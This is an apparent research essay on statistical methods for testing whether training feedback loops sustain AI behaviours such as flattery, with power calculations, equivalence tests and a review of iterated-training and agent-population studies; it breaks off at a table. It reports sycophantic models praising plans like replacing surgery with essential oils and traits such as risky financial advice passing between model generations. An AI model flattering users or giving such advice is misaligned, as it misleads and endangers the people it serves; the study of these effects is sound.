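Ecologists distinguish *statistical* density dependence, a population's tendency to return to its usual size, from *ecological* density dependence, in which crowding causes the return. Gebreyohannes and Houlahan say Wolda, Dennis and Taper argued convincingly that the first is only weak evidence for the second. Bradshaw and Herrando‐Pérez (2023), in *Logistic‐growth models measuring density feedback are sensitive to population declines*, cite an example from 109 censuses of birds and mammals. Feedback should work through survival or fertility, but the measured effects of crowding on these explained less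 than 10% of the variation in the strength of the feedback estimated from the counts.

The strength of the return is also a poor guide to its cause. Ziebarth and colleagues describe a fly whose larvae eat the seeds of one plant. In 11 of 22 years the larvae attacked more than 90% of the seed pods, so competition for food was intense. Yet the number of flies varied more than a hundredfold, because the number of seeds did. The population may have followed its food supply closely throughout, but someone with only the fly counts would have seen little sign of regulation. Similarly, a company that often changes its target for refusals could have a strong corrective loop even though its refusal rate never seems to settle.

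A loop with a delay leaves a distinctive trace. If user ratings take three extra rounds to reach training, this round's flattery affects the score four rounds later in a way that the scores in between don't fully account for. But with a loop gain of 0.05, an observer who knew the exact form of the equation would still need about 1,260 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the trace. At one model every two months, that is 210 years. Old data that developers reuse after the same delay would leave the same trace, and researchers could tell the two apart only with a lasting cut.

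## When does a null result count against a maintenance claim?

Suppose researchers cut the loop, wait ten rounds and find no difference between the arms. A defender of the maintenance claim can fairly ask for more rounds if the loop is slow.

### The appeal to the long run

Elster criticised Marxist theories of the state for "juggling with the time scale". If a government acts against capitalists' short-term interests, the theorist answers that it is protecting their long-term interests, so no policy can count against the theory. Elster called this "heads I win, tails you lose". In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) he objected to a similar move, in which the theorist changes the beneficiary. A participant in the seminar whose notes begin with Williams summarises the objection: any state action can be said to serve the individual capitalist, the capitalist class or Capital as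 a whole, so no evidence can count against the theory.

Elster later made the point about time more mildly, in a 1986 essay for a collection edited by John Roemer. He wrote that theorists have a great deal of leeway because they can stop tracing consequences wherever it suits them, though it would be too much to say that a suitable choice of time scale can show that anything benefits anything.

The earlier book also makes a stronger argument, that an appeal to the long run is inconsistent with explanation by feedback. A person can accept a loss now for a gain later, but feedback depends only on effects that have already occurred. If a practice survives because of its effects, harmful early effects should end it before the good ones arrive.

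This is only true if the early effects remove the practice completely. Suppose flattery annoys users at first, which takes 0.05 points off the next round's score for each point of flattery, but also attracts users who like it, whose ratings add 0.10 points twenty rounds later:

x(t+1) = 2 + 0.9·x(t) − 0.05·x(t) + 0.10·x(t−20)

The score starts at 20, the level without a loop. For the first twenty rounds only the annoyance affects it, and it falls to about 14. The outside cause keeps it above zero by adding 2 points a round. Then the favourable ratings start to arrive, and the score eventually climbs to 2/(1 − 0.85 − 0.10) = 40. So a feedback loop can first weaken a behaviour and later raise it above its no-loop level, provided that something else sustains the behaviour in the meantime.

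The example also weakens the excuse that the benefits are still to come. In a chain that has settled at 40, the ratings earned twenty rounds ago are arriving now. If researchers replace all current ratings with archived ones, the score starts falling towards 20 at once, by the usual 10% of the remaining gap per round. A behaviour that was slow to build up therefore need not be slow to start fading. Anyone defending the maintenance claim has to attribute the lack of change since the cut to dead time or a high carry-over.

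### A claim that can fail

A null result can count against a claim that specifies the size and timing of the effect. Suppose the claim is that the loop accounts for 20 points of flattery, with a time constant of 9.5 rounds and a dead time of two. The predicted difference in round 10 is then 11.4 points. With 14 chains per arm, a sigma of 12 and a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers have an 80% chance of excluding a difference that large if the loop does nothing. They would need the same number of chains for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the claim were true.

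The defender may then say that the time constant is really 50 rounds, which implies a difference of only 3.0 points in round 10. The null result would then be compatible with a loop, but it would still count against the original claim. The longer time constant also changes the practical advice. At one new model every two months, 50 rounds take more than eight years, so a company that wants less flattery next year should look for another way to reduce it.

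Often, though, the theory behind the claim doesn't supply a time constant, so nobody stated one. Elster's complaint is then stronger, but two measurements can still limit what the defender may say.

Researchers can measure how much of a change carries over from round to round in chains with the loop cut. They can shift half of these chains by 40 points and compare them with the other half ten rounds later. About 14 points of the shift will remain if the time constant is 9.5 rounds, and about 33 if it is 50. Seven chains in each group are enough to tell these apart. If the time constant is 9.5 rounds, a defender of the maintenance claim can't attribute the null result to slowly changing weights.

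The other is the first link of the loop, from the model's behaviour to the training data. A slower recipe changes how quickly the next model follows its data, but a loop worth 20 of the 40 points still needs each point of flattery in the model to add half a point to the data. If a one-round test shows that this link is missing, the loop cannot work on any time scale. Elster makes a similar recommendation in the 1986 essay, calling a shorter lag between cause and effect the best protection against mistaking a correlation for an explanation.

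Neither measurement covers a loop that runs through slow changes in people. If users take years to acquire a taste for flattery, the first link in the loop is slow, and we can't infer its speed from the training recipe. The reply to Elster is incomplete for such loops. A null result can exclude only some combinations of effect size and speed.

Training recipes may also change too often for a very slow loop to have much effect. At two months a round, a loop with a time constant of 200 rounds would take 33 years to complete 63% of its effect. Such a loop might exist, but it would explain little about the behaviour of any actual model. Elster makes a similar argument about societies, where the environment usually changes too fast for institutions to get near an equilibrium.

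### "No significant difference"

Many null results exclude much less than researchers suppose. In a hypothetical experiment with five chains per arm and a sigma of 12 points, the intact arm scores 8 points higher on average than the cut arm. The standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so p is about 0.3 and the result is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 26 points, so the data are compatible both with no loop and with a loop that accounts for all 20 points.

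Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, called misreading non-significant results a far greater problem than overvaluing small but significant ones. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, cite a trial which concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections. Its confidence interval extended to an absolute reduction in risk of 18 percentage points. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of 25%, so if that figure was also absolute, the trial did rule out a reduction that large. "Not effective" was still too strong a conclusion, because many parents would care about a reduction of 18 points.

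Psychologists make the same mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

### How an equivalence test works

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Lakens explains in his textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that even if the true difference is zero, the observed difference will vary around zero. The chapter traces the solution to Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed in 1954 to test whether two averages differ by less than the smallest difference of practical interest.

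An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers fix a margin in advance, say 5 points either way, and try to reject the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. The common version uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the observed difference is significantly below +5 and the other for whether it is significantly above −5. If both results are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

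Lakens gives an approximate formula for the sample size when the true difference is zero. In the terms used here it is

chains per arm = 2·(1.645 + 1.28)²·sigma² / margin²

The 1.645 is the one-sided threshold. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the test can fail if the observed difference is either too high or too low, and 80% power allows each failure only 10% of the time. With a sigma of 12 and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 98.7, or 99 chains per arm. An ordinary test needs 91 per arm to detect a true difference of 5 points.

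The 99 chains give 80% power only if the true difference is zero. If it is 2 points, which is still well within the margin, power falls to about 54%. With fewer than about 32 chains per arm, the test cannot succeed, because the confidence interval is wider than the range from −5 to +5.

Researchers who care only whether the loop sustains the behaviour can drop the lower bound and test whether the difference is below +5. The test requires 72 chains per arm, and it can't show that the loop doesn't suppress the behaviour.

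An equivalence test and an ordinary test test different hypotheses, so together they have four possible outcomes. The table gives the intact arm's score minus the cut arm's score and treats sigma as known.

| Chains per arm | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Within the margin, no effect detected |
| 99 | 6.0 | 3.2 to 8.8 | 2.7 to 9.3 | Effect detected, may exceed the margin |
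| 400 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.8 to 4.2 | Effect detected, but within the margin |
| 99 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 5.3 | −0.8 to 5.8 | Undecided |

The observed difference is the same in the last two rows. With 400 chains, it shows that the loop's effect at that round is too small to matter, but with 99 chains it is inconclusive. Small experiments on training loops will nearly always be inconclusive, although researchers may be tempted to report that the effect is too small to matter.

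Choosing the margin is the hard part. When there is no theory to guide the choice, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. For five chains per arm and a sigma of 12, that would be about 22 points, more than the loop contributes in the running example. A laboratory could then report that its arms were equivalent even if the loop accounted for half of the flattery. Setting the margin this way is useful because it makes a study's limits explicit, but readers still have to ask whether they would care about an effect just inside the margin.

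It is better to base the margin on the claim under attack. Lakens describes a study with 21 people per group which found that exposure to organic food made moral judgments harsher by 0.81 standard deviations. Researchers repeated it with about 90 people per group and set their margin at 0.48, the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Their results ruled out anything larger. (In points on the rating scale, Lakens's worked example uses a slightly narrower margin than 0.48 implies, and the result still passes.) The reasoning is that the original study couldn't have provided good evidence for a smaller effect. The same rule would work for repeating an experiment on a loop, as long as both experiments ran for the same number of rounds.

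### Which loops does a null result exclude?

A maintenance claim is about the gap between the resting levels, which can differ from the gap in the particular round that an equivalence test examines. During the dead time, for example, the arms are equivalent no matter how strong the loop is.

To get from one to the other, take the upper confidence limit on the difference and divide it by the share of the fall that should have happened by then:

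largest gap not excluded = upper limit / (1 − e^(−(T−d)/tau))

Suppose the upper limit is 5 points in round 10, after a dead time of two rounds. With a time constant of 9.5 rounds, 57% of the fall should be complete, so the result excludes gaps above 5/0.57, or about 9 points. With a time constant of 50 rounds, only 15% should be complete, so the result excludes only gaps above 34 points. The other columns show what the same upper limit would exclude in a longer run.

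| Time constant in rounds | Round 10 excludes gaps above | Round 20 excludes gaps above | Round 40 excludes gaps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| 50 | 34 | 17 | 9 |
| 100 | 65 | 30 | 16 |
| 200 | nothing | 58 | 29 |

With a time constant of 200 rounds, the limit in round 10 would be 128 points, which is more than the whole scale. Flattery stands at 40 points and cannot fall by more than that, so the round 10 result excludes nothing if the time constant is above 60 rounds. The result also cannot rule out a 20-point loop if its time constant is above 28 rounds, equivalent to a carry-over above about 0.96. This threshold is easy to report, and a reader who knows the recipe can judge whether such a carry-over is plausible.

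If the dead time was six rounds instead of two, the limit in the first cell rises from 9 points to 15.

Roe and colleagues were suitably cautious about their near-null result. They called the 12 cases of growth in 270 trials with generated documents reassuring for safety if the result generalises to other traits and training settings, and if growth comes only from quirks of particular runs. Slow growth could go unnoticed, because a trait that gained half a point per round would need 30 rounds to pass their 15-point threshold. They also tested for growth, so a loop that merely holds a trait at its present level would count as a null. A rate of 12 in 270 is small for one trait, but if a developer had 20 traits to worry about, each with that chance of growing independently of the others, at least one would grow about 60% of the time.

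### Persistence is not permanence

The opposite error is to see a behaviour survive a cut and conclude that it is permanent. Suppose researchers cut the loop and establish that the flattery score, which began at 40, fell by no more than 10% in 20 rounds. If the behaviour is fading exponentially towards zero, then

e^(−20/tau) ≥ 0.9, so tau ≥ 20/0.105 = 190 rounds

and the half-life is at least 0.69 × 190, or about 130 rounds. This is all that the result shows. It doesn't distinguish a half-life of 150 rounds from one of 15,000, or from no fading at all.

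Even the figure of 130 depends on the assumption that the behaviour will eventually fall to zero. If part of the behaviour has an outside cause, the cut can't remove that part, so the same 4-point fall is a larger share of what the cut can remove, and the bound is weaker.

| Level the score is heading for | Shortest half-life compatible with a fall of 4 points in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 132 rounds |
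| 20 | 62 rounds |
| 30 | 27 rounds |
| 36 | no limit |

In the last row, the fall may already be over, because the loop accounted for 4 points that faded quickly and the remaining 36 don't depend on it. Persistence after the cut is therefore compatible with both a large, slow loop and a small, fast one. Two rounds of dead time would lower the first figure from 132 to 118.

How long fading takes also depends on its shape. If developers restart from a base model but keep adding clean data to an old pool, a fall of at most 10% in 20 rounds means that the pool held at least 180 batches at the cut. A 50% fall would then take at least 180 rounds, and a 90% fall at least 1,620. Under exponential fading, a 90% fall would take at least about 440 rounds.

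With a sigma of 12, a one-sided test requires 112 chains per arm to show that a fall was no more than 4 points, even if the true fall is zero. A handful of chains that look flat for 20 rounds does not put a useful bound on the half-life.

At the company's pace of two months a round, a half-life of 130 rounds is about 22 years. The behaviour may therefore be practically permanent there, and anyone who wants it gone will have to train it away. A laboratory that can run a round in an hour would see half of the behaviour disappear within a week.

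### What a null result does to belief

A confidence limit rules out some loops but doesn't change how probable the others are relative to one another. A Bayesian analysis assigns each possibility a probability before the experiment, then multiplies it by how probable the result would be if that possibility were true. Lakens mentions Bayesian methods as an alternative but prefers equivalence tests for researchers who don't want to change their statistical philosophy. For slow loops, a Bayesian analysis is worth doing, at least as an exercise, because it shows which possibilities become more probable after the result and which become less so.

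Suppose that an experiment with 31 chains per arm finds no difference between the arms in round 10. The standard error is 3.0 points, which puts the upper limit at 5 as before. Suppose also that either there is no loop, or there is a loop worth 20 points with a time constant of 9.5, 50 or 200 rounds. Two researchers, Ann and Ben, both start with even odds that a loop exists, but Ann expects it to be fast and Ben expects it to be slow.

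| Possibility | Predicted difference | Fit to the result, relative to no loop | Ann, before and after | Ben, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 1 | 50% → 88% | 50% → 57% |
| Time constant 9.5 | 11.4 | 0.001 | 40% → under 1% | 5% → under 1% |
| Time constant 50 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 8% → 9% | 15% → 11% |
| Time constant 200 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 2% → 3% | 30% → 33% |

Ann and Ben both abandon the fast loop. Ann's belief in any loop falls from 50% to 12%, while Ben's falls only to 43%. Both have updated correctly. Ben expected almost no difference between the arms in round 10, so he learned little from seeing none. If the arms were still level in round 40, that score alone would lower Ann's belief in a loop to 2% and Ben's to 24%.

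This makes Elster's complaint more precise. Ben can justifiably keep believing in a slow loop if he expected one before the experiment, but Ann cannot justifiably adopt Ben's prior after seeing the result. Ben's caution also means that a success would support his version of the loop claim less. Had the difference in round 10 been 11.4 points, it would have supported Ann's version more than seven times as strongly as Ben's, because she had put most of her belief on that outcome. Hedging across every time scale protects a claim against failure but reduces the credit it gets for a success, and Elster's theorists wanted the protection without that reduction.

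The hard part is choosing the prior, because there are several ways to spread belief evenly over the possible time constants. If every time constant from 1 to 1,000 rounds is equally likely, 90% of the belief lies above 100 rounds, where a short experiment can hardly test it. If belief is spread evenly over the logarithm of the time constant, 33% lies above 100 rounds. If every carry-over from 0 to 1 is equally likely, only 1% does. All three priors seem neutral, but they would lead to very different readings of the same null result. Measuring the carry-over gives a much better basis for a prior than any of them. Where nobody can measure it, researchers should report the result under at least two priors, as in the table.

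No finite experiment can change the odds between no loop and a loop too slow to produce a visible difference during the experiment. Failing to rule out this part of the maintenance claim is therefore not evidence for it.

### What to write down beforehand

Researchers can prevent most of these disputes by agreeing on four things before they cut the loop.

The *horizon* is the round in which they will compare the arms, plus the dead time and the slowest time constant the test is meant to cover. For the flattery example, they might choose round 16, a dead time of two rounds and a time constant of up to 9.5 rounds. If a defender later proposes 50 rounds, everybody can see that this is a new claim and the old one has failed.

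The *smallest effect of interest* should refer to the resting levels, because the claim is about them. If nobody would change the pipeline for less than 10 points, the corresponding difference in round 16 is 7.7 points. With 38 chains per arm, the experiment has at least 80% power to detect that difference if the loop contributes 10 points, and at least 80% power to exclude it if the loop contributes nothing.

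The *outcome* has to be one number per chain, from a fixed set of prompts and a fixed judge, and researchers should say whether they expect its average or its spread to change. Otherwise a defender of the claim can switch from flattery to compliments or answer length, much as Elster's theorists switched beneficiaries. Testing several outcomes also raises the chance of at least one false positive, to 23% for five independent outcomes each tested at the 5% level.

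The *stopping rule* has to prevent researchers who hope for an effect from training until a difference becomes significant, and those who hope for a null from stopping before the behaviour has had time to fade. Even with the fast time constant, an upper limit of 5 points in round 5 excludes only gaps above 18, whereas the same limit in round 20 excludes gaps above 6. If the researchers may want a longer run, they can plan a second comparison in round 40 and use a stricter threshold for both comparisons. They should also decide in advance what to do if the result is still undecided in round 40, because by then the two groups will have reasons to prefer different answers.

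## What do the published experiments allow us to conclude?

Published experiments show that a trait can pass from model to model for many rounds, and that training on models' own text can change what later models write. They provide much less evidence on whether a settled behaviour would fade if the feedback stopped. Most researchers set the strength of the feedback at the start and never changed it, and many ran only one chain per setting.

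### Seven traits passed from model to model

Roe and colleagues tested seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. They created each starting model from examples of a trait, sometimes fewer than 20, and then trained the later models on their predecessors' output in three ways:

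- In supervised finetuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas.
- In document finetuning, each model learned from documents that its predecessor had written freely after a short opening phrase.
- In preference training, each model saw pairs of answers and learned to favour its predecessor's answer over the original model's.

With the first two methods, traits mostly stayed level or faded. "Idempotent" in the paper's title describes an operation that changes nothing when repeated. Growth of 15 points or more was rare and usually came with a loss of coherence, so a rising score can be a sign that the model is breaking down. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by answering mostly with lucky emojis, and models that became more hopeless got stuck repeating apologies. But sycophantic models stayed more fluent,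 and praised users for plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

Some traits persisted for at least 20 rounds of supervised finetuning. Each round restarted from the original model, so a trait could survive only through the training data. The copying must have been very accurate, because if each round had passed on 95% of the trait, only 36% would have been left after 20 rounds.

This is good evidence that data can carry a trait from one model to the next, but it doesn't compare an intact loop with a cut one. That comparison would require some chains to train on the same number of answers from a source that the current model doesn't influence, such as the original model. It matters because a trait may be present without the loop. The two models used in the sycophancy experiments scored about 20 and 23 before anyone trained them to flatter. Since nothing carries over in the weights,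 a cut would take full effect in a single round, so the experiment would take little compute.

### Ten repeats of the same setting

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true rate of growth in the ten-chain repeats of superstitious optimism and sycophancy. It also covers two settings for hopelessness that Roe and colleagues repeated in the same way, with new seeds but the same starting model.

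| Trait and setting | Chains that grew | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Hopelessness, restarting each round | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| Hopelessness, keeping the weights | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The upper limit for 0 of 10 is the rate p at which ten chains would all fail to grow only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives

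p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.31

When 5 of 10 chains grow, the lower limit is the probability of growth per chain at which five or more would grow only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which five or fewer would grow only 2.5% of the time.

A trait that never grew in ten chains might still grow in almost a third of all chains. Researchers would need 72 chains without growth to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 370 to show that it is below 1%.

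When Roe and colleagues also retrained the starting model with a new seed, no chain grew in any of these four settings. Across all their repeats, 43 of 170 chains grew with the original starting model and 1 of 170 with a retrained one. The 1 in 170 mostly reflects how hard it is to create the starting model, rather than how fragile growth is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait and the loop had nothing to amplify. With hopelessness, 14 examples barely produced the trait, 16 brought the score to about 40%, and 18 brought it past 80%, so a new seed could easily leave the model without it.

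### Different settings are not replicates

In document finetuning, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials, which covered three traits, four models and various amounts of data. If all the trials were repeats of one experiment, the estimated chance of growth would be 4.4%, with an interval from about 2% to 8%. Because the settings differed, every setting might have a 4.4% chance of growth, or 12 settings might always produce growth and the other 258 never.

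Avoiding the 12 settings would remove the growth if it depended entirely on the settings, but would achieve nothing if the growth were pure chance. Only repeated runs within a setting can distinguish these explanations.

The repeated supervised finetuning experiments suggest that settings matter a great deal. Roe and colleagues ran four sycophancy settings ten times each. Growth occurred in five of the ten chains in one setting and in none of the 30 chains in the other three. If growth were equally likely in all four settings, all five cases would fall in the same setting only about once in 650 times.

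Averaging over settings hides how much the rate differs between traits. The 43 cases in 170 chains give an overall rate of 25%, but 36 of them came from the 60 chains involving hopelessness. The other 110 chains produced seven cases, a rate of 6%. An interval of about 19% to 33% around the overall rate would look precise, but it would depend on how often the researchers happened to repeat each trait.

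Selection also exaggerates the first result, because some chains in a search through hundreds of settings will grow by luck. If every trial had a 4.4% chance of growth, someone who picked one of the 12 successes and repeated it ten times would see no growth 64% of the time. The failure to reproduce superstitious optimism is therefore unsurprising, and the original case should not count as an eleventh observation because it was selected for its growth.

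### Growth in preference training

In preference training, traits usually grew only when the weights carried over from round to round. In those runs, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Scores in the early rounds were close to the original model's, so a very short experiment could have missed the growth.

The exception among chains that restarted each round used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even its score stopped rising after the second round. But keeping the weights isn't enough by itself. A model that trained repeatedly on its own documents without restarting showed no significant growth, and hopelessness grew about as often with weights kept (16 of 30 chains) as with restarts (20 of 30).

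These results suggest that growth in preference training requires both carrying weights over from one round to the next and repeatedly pushing the model away from some other model's answers. Roe and colleagues found growth across many settings, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. But their published repeats with new seeds cover only supervised finetuning, so we don't know how much the results of preference training would vary between chains that differ only in their seed.

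The experiment also leaves open whether the feedback causes the growth. Researchers could test this by freezing the preferred answers after the first round and continuing to train the same model on them. Those answers would still show more of the trait than the original model's, so training might keep increasing the trait even though later models no longer influenced the data. If the trait grew just as much, repeated training in one direction would explain the growth, but if it levelled off, continued growth would depend on fresh answers in each round.

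### 1,600 chains on 800 sets of text

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked why some chains deteriorate more than others. They ran chains of 20 generations. In each generation, they finetuned a fresh base model with one to two billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool (8,000 human texts in the first generation). They then added 4,000 texts to the pool, a fixed share of them written by the new model and the rest by people.

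One set of experiments varied the share of new text written by models, and included chains with no model-written text. Because the amount of new text stayed the same, this comes close to comparing an intact loop with a missing one. With a collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new text. The losses in quality and diversity grew as the share rose to a half, then levelled off. So the loop caused deterioration in that recipe.

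But weakening a loop doesn't always reduce its effect. With Wikipedia paragraphs, Kovač and colleagues found the largest losses at intermediate shares of synthetic text. They suggest that models learn more readily from text that resembles what they would already write. At an intermediate share, a model would then learn mostly from a small amount of synthetic text and little from the human text. A toy simulation with this bias reproduced the pattern. If they are right, replacing half of the model-written text with human text could temporarily increase the losses, and a researcher who tested only a partial cut might draw the wrong conclusion about a complete one.

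For the largest experiment, they divided four collections of text into 200 clusters each and ran every cluster with two shares of model-written text, an eighth and a quarter, making 800 × 2 = 1,600 chains. The paper states that all experiments used five seeds, but five separate chains for each combination would make 8,000. Either each of the 1,600 results combines several seeds, or each cluster had a single chain at each share. The project's total of about 10,000 GPU-hours doesn't settle the question. It would allow under four minutes for each round of training and generation with five seeds, or about 19 minutes with one, and models this small can train quickly. Using five seeds wouldn't increase the number of datasets, which is 800 either way.

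Many varied chains can answer a question that a few identical ones cannot, namely how the outcome depends on the data. Suppose that the average loss varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that chains on the same dataset vary with a standard deviation of 12. A laboratory can afford 40 chains and wants the average over all such datasets:

variance = 10²/datasets + 12²/chains

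With ten chains on each of four datasets, the variance is 25 + 3.6 and the standard error is 5.3 points. With one chain on each of 40 datasets, the variance is 2.5 + 3.6 and the standard error is 2.5 points. The second design estimates the average more precisely and also shows which kinds of data go with larger losses. But it can't separate the effect of a dataset from the effect of a seed, so it gives little information about any single chain.

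Kovač and colleagues found that chains lost more quality and diversity when the human text had a varied vocabulary, and less when it was of higher quality. These are correlations between clusters that also differ in other ways. When the researchers split the collections by quality, higher-quality text reduced the losses for tweets but made no clear difference for Reddit posts.

They also trained 200 chains on mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Of the 21 significant predictors, only three linked the text of one site to losses on another. They tested 72 such links, so chance alone would make three or four significant at the 5% level. The result therefore gives no sign that deterioration spreads between sites, although it doesn't rule out weak effects.

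Repeating a chain from a single starting mixture can mislead, as the experiments on political tweets show. Kovač and colleagues started chains from five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators. Strong bias in either direction shrank, a moderate left-wing bias grew, and a moderate right-wing bias turned into a left-wing one. Ten repeats of the moderate left-wing chain alone would have suggested that training loops amplify bias.

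A single tendency could produce all three patterns. Suppose that 0 is far left, 50 is neutral and 100 is far right, and that every chain moves halfway towards 40. A chain at 20 moves to 30 and one at 80 moves to 60, so both become less extreme. A chain at 45 moves to 42.5, which increases its bias, and one at 55 moves to 47.5, which reverses it.

### Populations that pass on advice

Some researchers study generations of agents without retraining any model, which makes it practical to run many generations. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. After 12 rounds of play, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

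Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for each of three models. Cooperation declined very slightly in all five GPT-4o populations. The Gemini 1.5 Flash populations varied, and several improved before collapsing. Cooperation rose in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations and failed to develop in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes call the growth in Claude's cooperation reliable, but three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%. They also published a plot of ten further Claude runs.

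The first generation seemed to decide the outcome. In the two Claude populations that failed, agents initially gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level to get started. The evidence is thin, because even if initial donations were unrelated to success, the three successful populations would be the three most generous one time in ten. Researchers could test the idea by choosing the first generation's strategies themselves. If four generous populations all succeeded and four less generous ones all failed, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.03. The eight runs would cost about $82, at the published cost of $10.21 each.

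In another version of the game, agents could pay to punish others. Claude populations then ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four in 7,200. The threat of punishment may have been enough to deter selfish agents, but with five runs in each version, the difference could also be due to chance.

Claude's cooperation may also have grown without any selection. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, so the model may tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They could have tested it by choosing the survivors at random in some populations.

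*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison. Each population had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with rewritten versions of profitable agents' prompts. In a neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and also chose the new agents' parents at random. They ran ten populations per condition for 25 rounds and counted each population as one observation.

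Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market and from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition. Without the neutral condition, readers would have credited the whole 57-point rise to selection, though rewriting alone may produce a 29-point rise. The neutral rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof that rewriting has no effect.

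The neutral condition may overstate the effect of rewriting, because it produced about 48 new prompts per population, compared with about 19 in the market that punished wrong answers. If each rewrite nudges prompts towards more careful work, the neutral populations were nudged more often. A better-matched experiment would remove the same number of agents per round in both conditions.

A second market charged agents for the length of their output and didn't penalize mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10%, because shorter answers left less room for step-by-step reasoning. In eight of the ten populations, all the final agents descended from one founder, which is a good reason not to count them as 20 independent observations.

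Studies without retraining can use far more populations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes simulations in which 512 users imitate one another's choice of AI assistant for 2,000 generations, with 100 independent runs for each game and group size. An outcome that never occurs in 100 runs probably has a true rate below about 4%. But because the language models stay fixed in all these studies, the results can't show how quickly a behaviour fades from a model's weights.

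### Two stable outcomes

Averaging over populations that end up at two different levels can hide the effect of the loop. Suppose that the distance of a population's average donation from 50% grows by a fifth each generation:

x(t+1) = 50 + 1.2·(x(t) − 50)

A population that starts at 47% falls to about 35% by the tenth generation, while one that starts at 53% rises to about 65%. Each must eventually stop near an end of the scale. If half of the populations start at each level, their average stays at exactly 50%, so anyone who plots only the average will see no change.

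A rising average is just as ambiguous, because more populations may be cooperating or the same number may be cooperating more. More runs make the average more precise but don't resolve this ambiguity. Readers can distinguish the two cases from plots of every run, like those Vallinder and Hughes published.

The effect of an intervention then depends on when it happens. Raising donations by ten points in the first generation takes the population at 47% to 57%, and cooperation grows from there. The same increase in the tenth generation takes it from about 35% to 45%, which is still below 50%, so donations fall again. Someone who tested only the later increase might conclude that donations don't influence later generations, even though that influence causes the decline.

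### Populations whose models are retrained

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, retrained populations of small language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After each round they pooled the models' generated texts, shuffled them and divided them equally for the next round. They measured perplexity on real text, where lower is better.

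The best population size depended on the length of the run. A single model did best over the first few rounds because it trained on all the data, so a two-round experiment would have favored it. Over ten rounds, however, it deteriorated fastest, and a population of four had the best average score. A population of 16 started badly, with each model training on a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. When Hodel and West extended one experiment to 20 rounds, the best size increased further.

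Adding 10% real text to each round reduced the deterioration but didn't remove the advantage of larger populations. However, the 16 models in a population share one pool, so they count as one observation.

A population of retrained models can contain many loops at once. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse models that train on real data and on one another's output. They define the gain of a cycle as the average factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step around it, using the geometric mean because the factors multiply.

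For example, suppose that two models each take half of their synthetic data from themselves and half from the other, and that training passes on 80% of any deviation in that data. Each step then carries a factor of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so every cycle has a gain of 0.4 per step. But a deviation that both models share reaches each of them by two paths, so 80% of it remains after each round. If researchers replace the other model's output with real data, 40% remains after each round, because each model still learns from its own output. To measure the full effect of the feedback, they would have to replace that output too.

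Agents can also learn from each other while they interact. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* describes populations of up to 1,000 neural network agents that develop a shared language. One of its experiments used 30 independent runs per setting, so replication on this scale is practical when the networks are small.

### What each experiment supports

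The table covers the main experiments on iterated training and on generations of agents.

| Study | Rounds | Independent chains | Intervention | Supportable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
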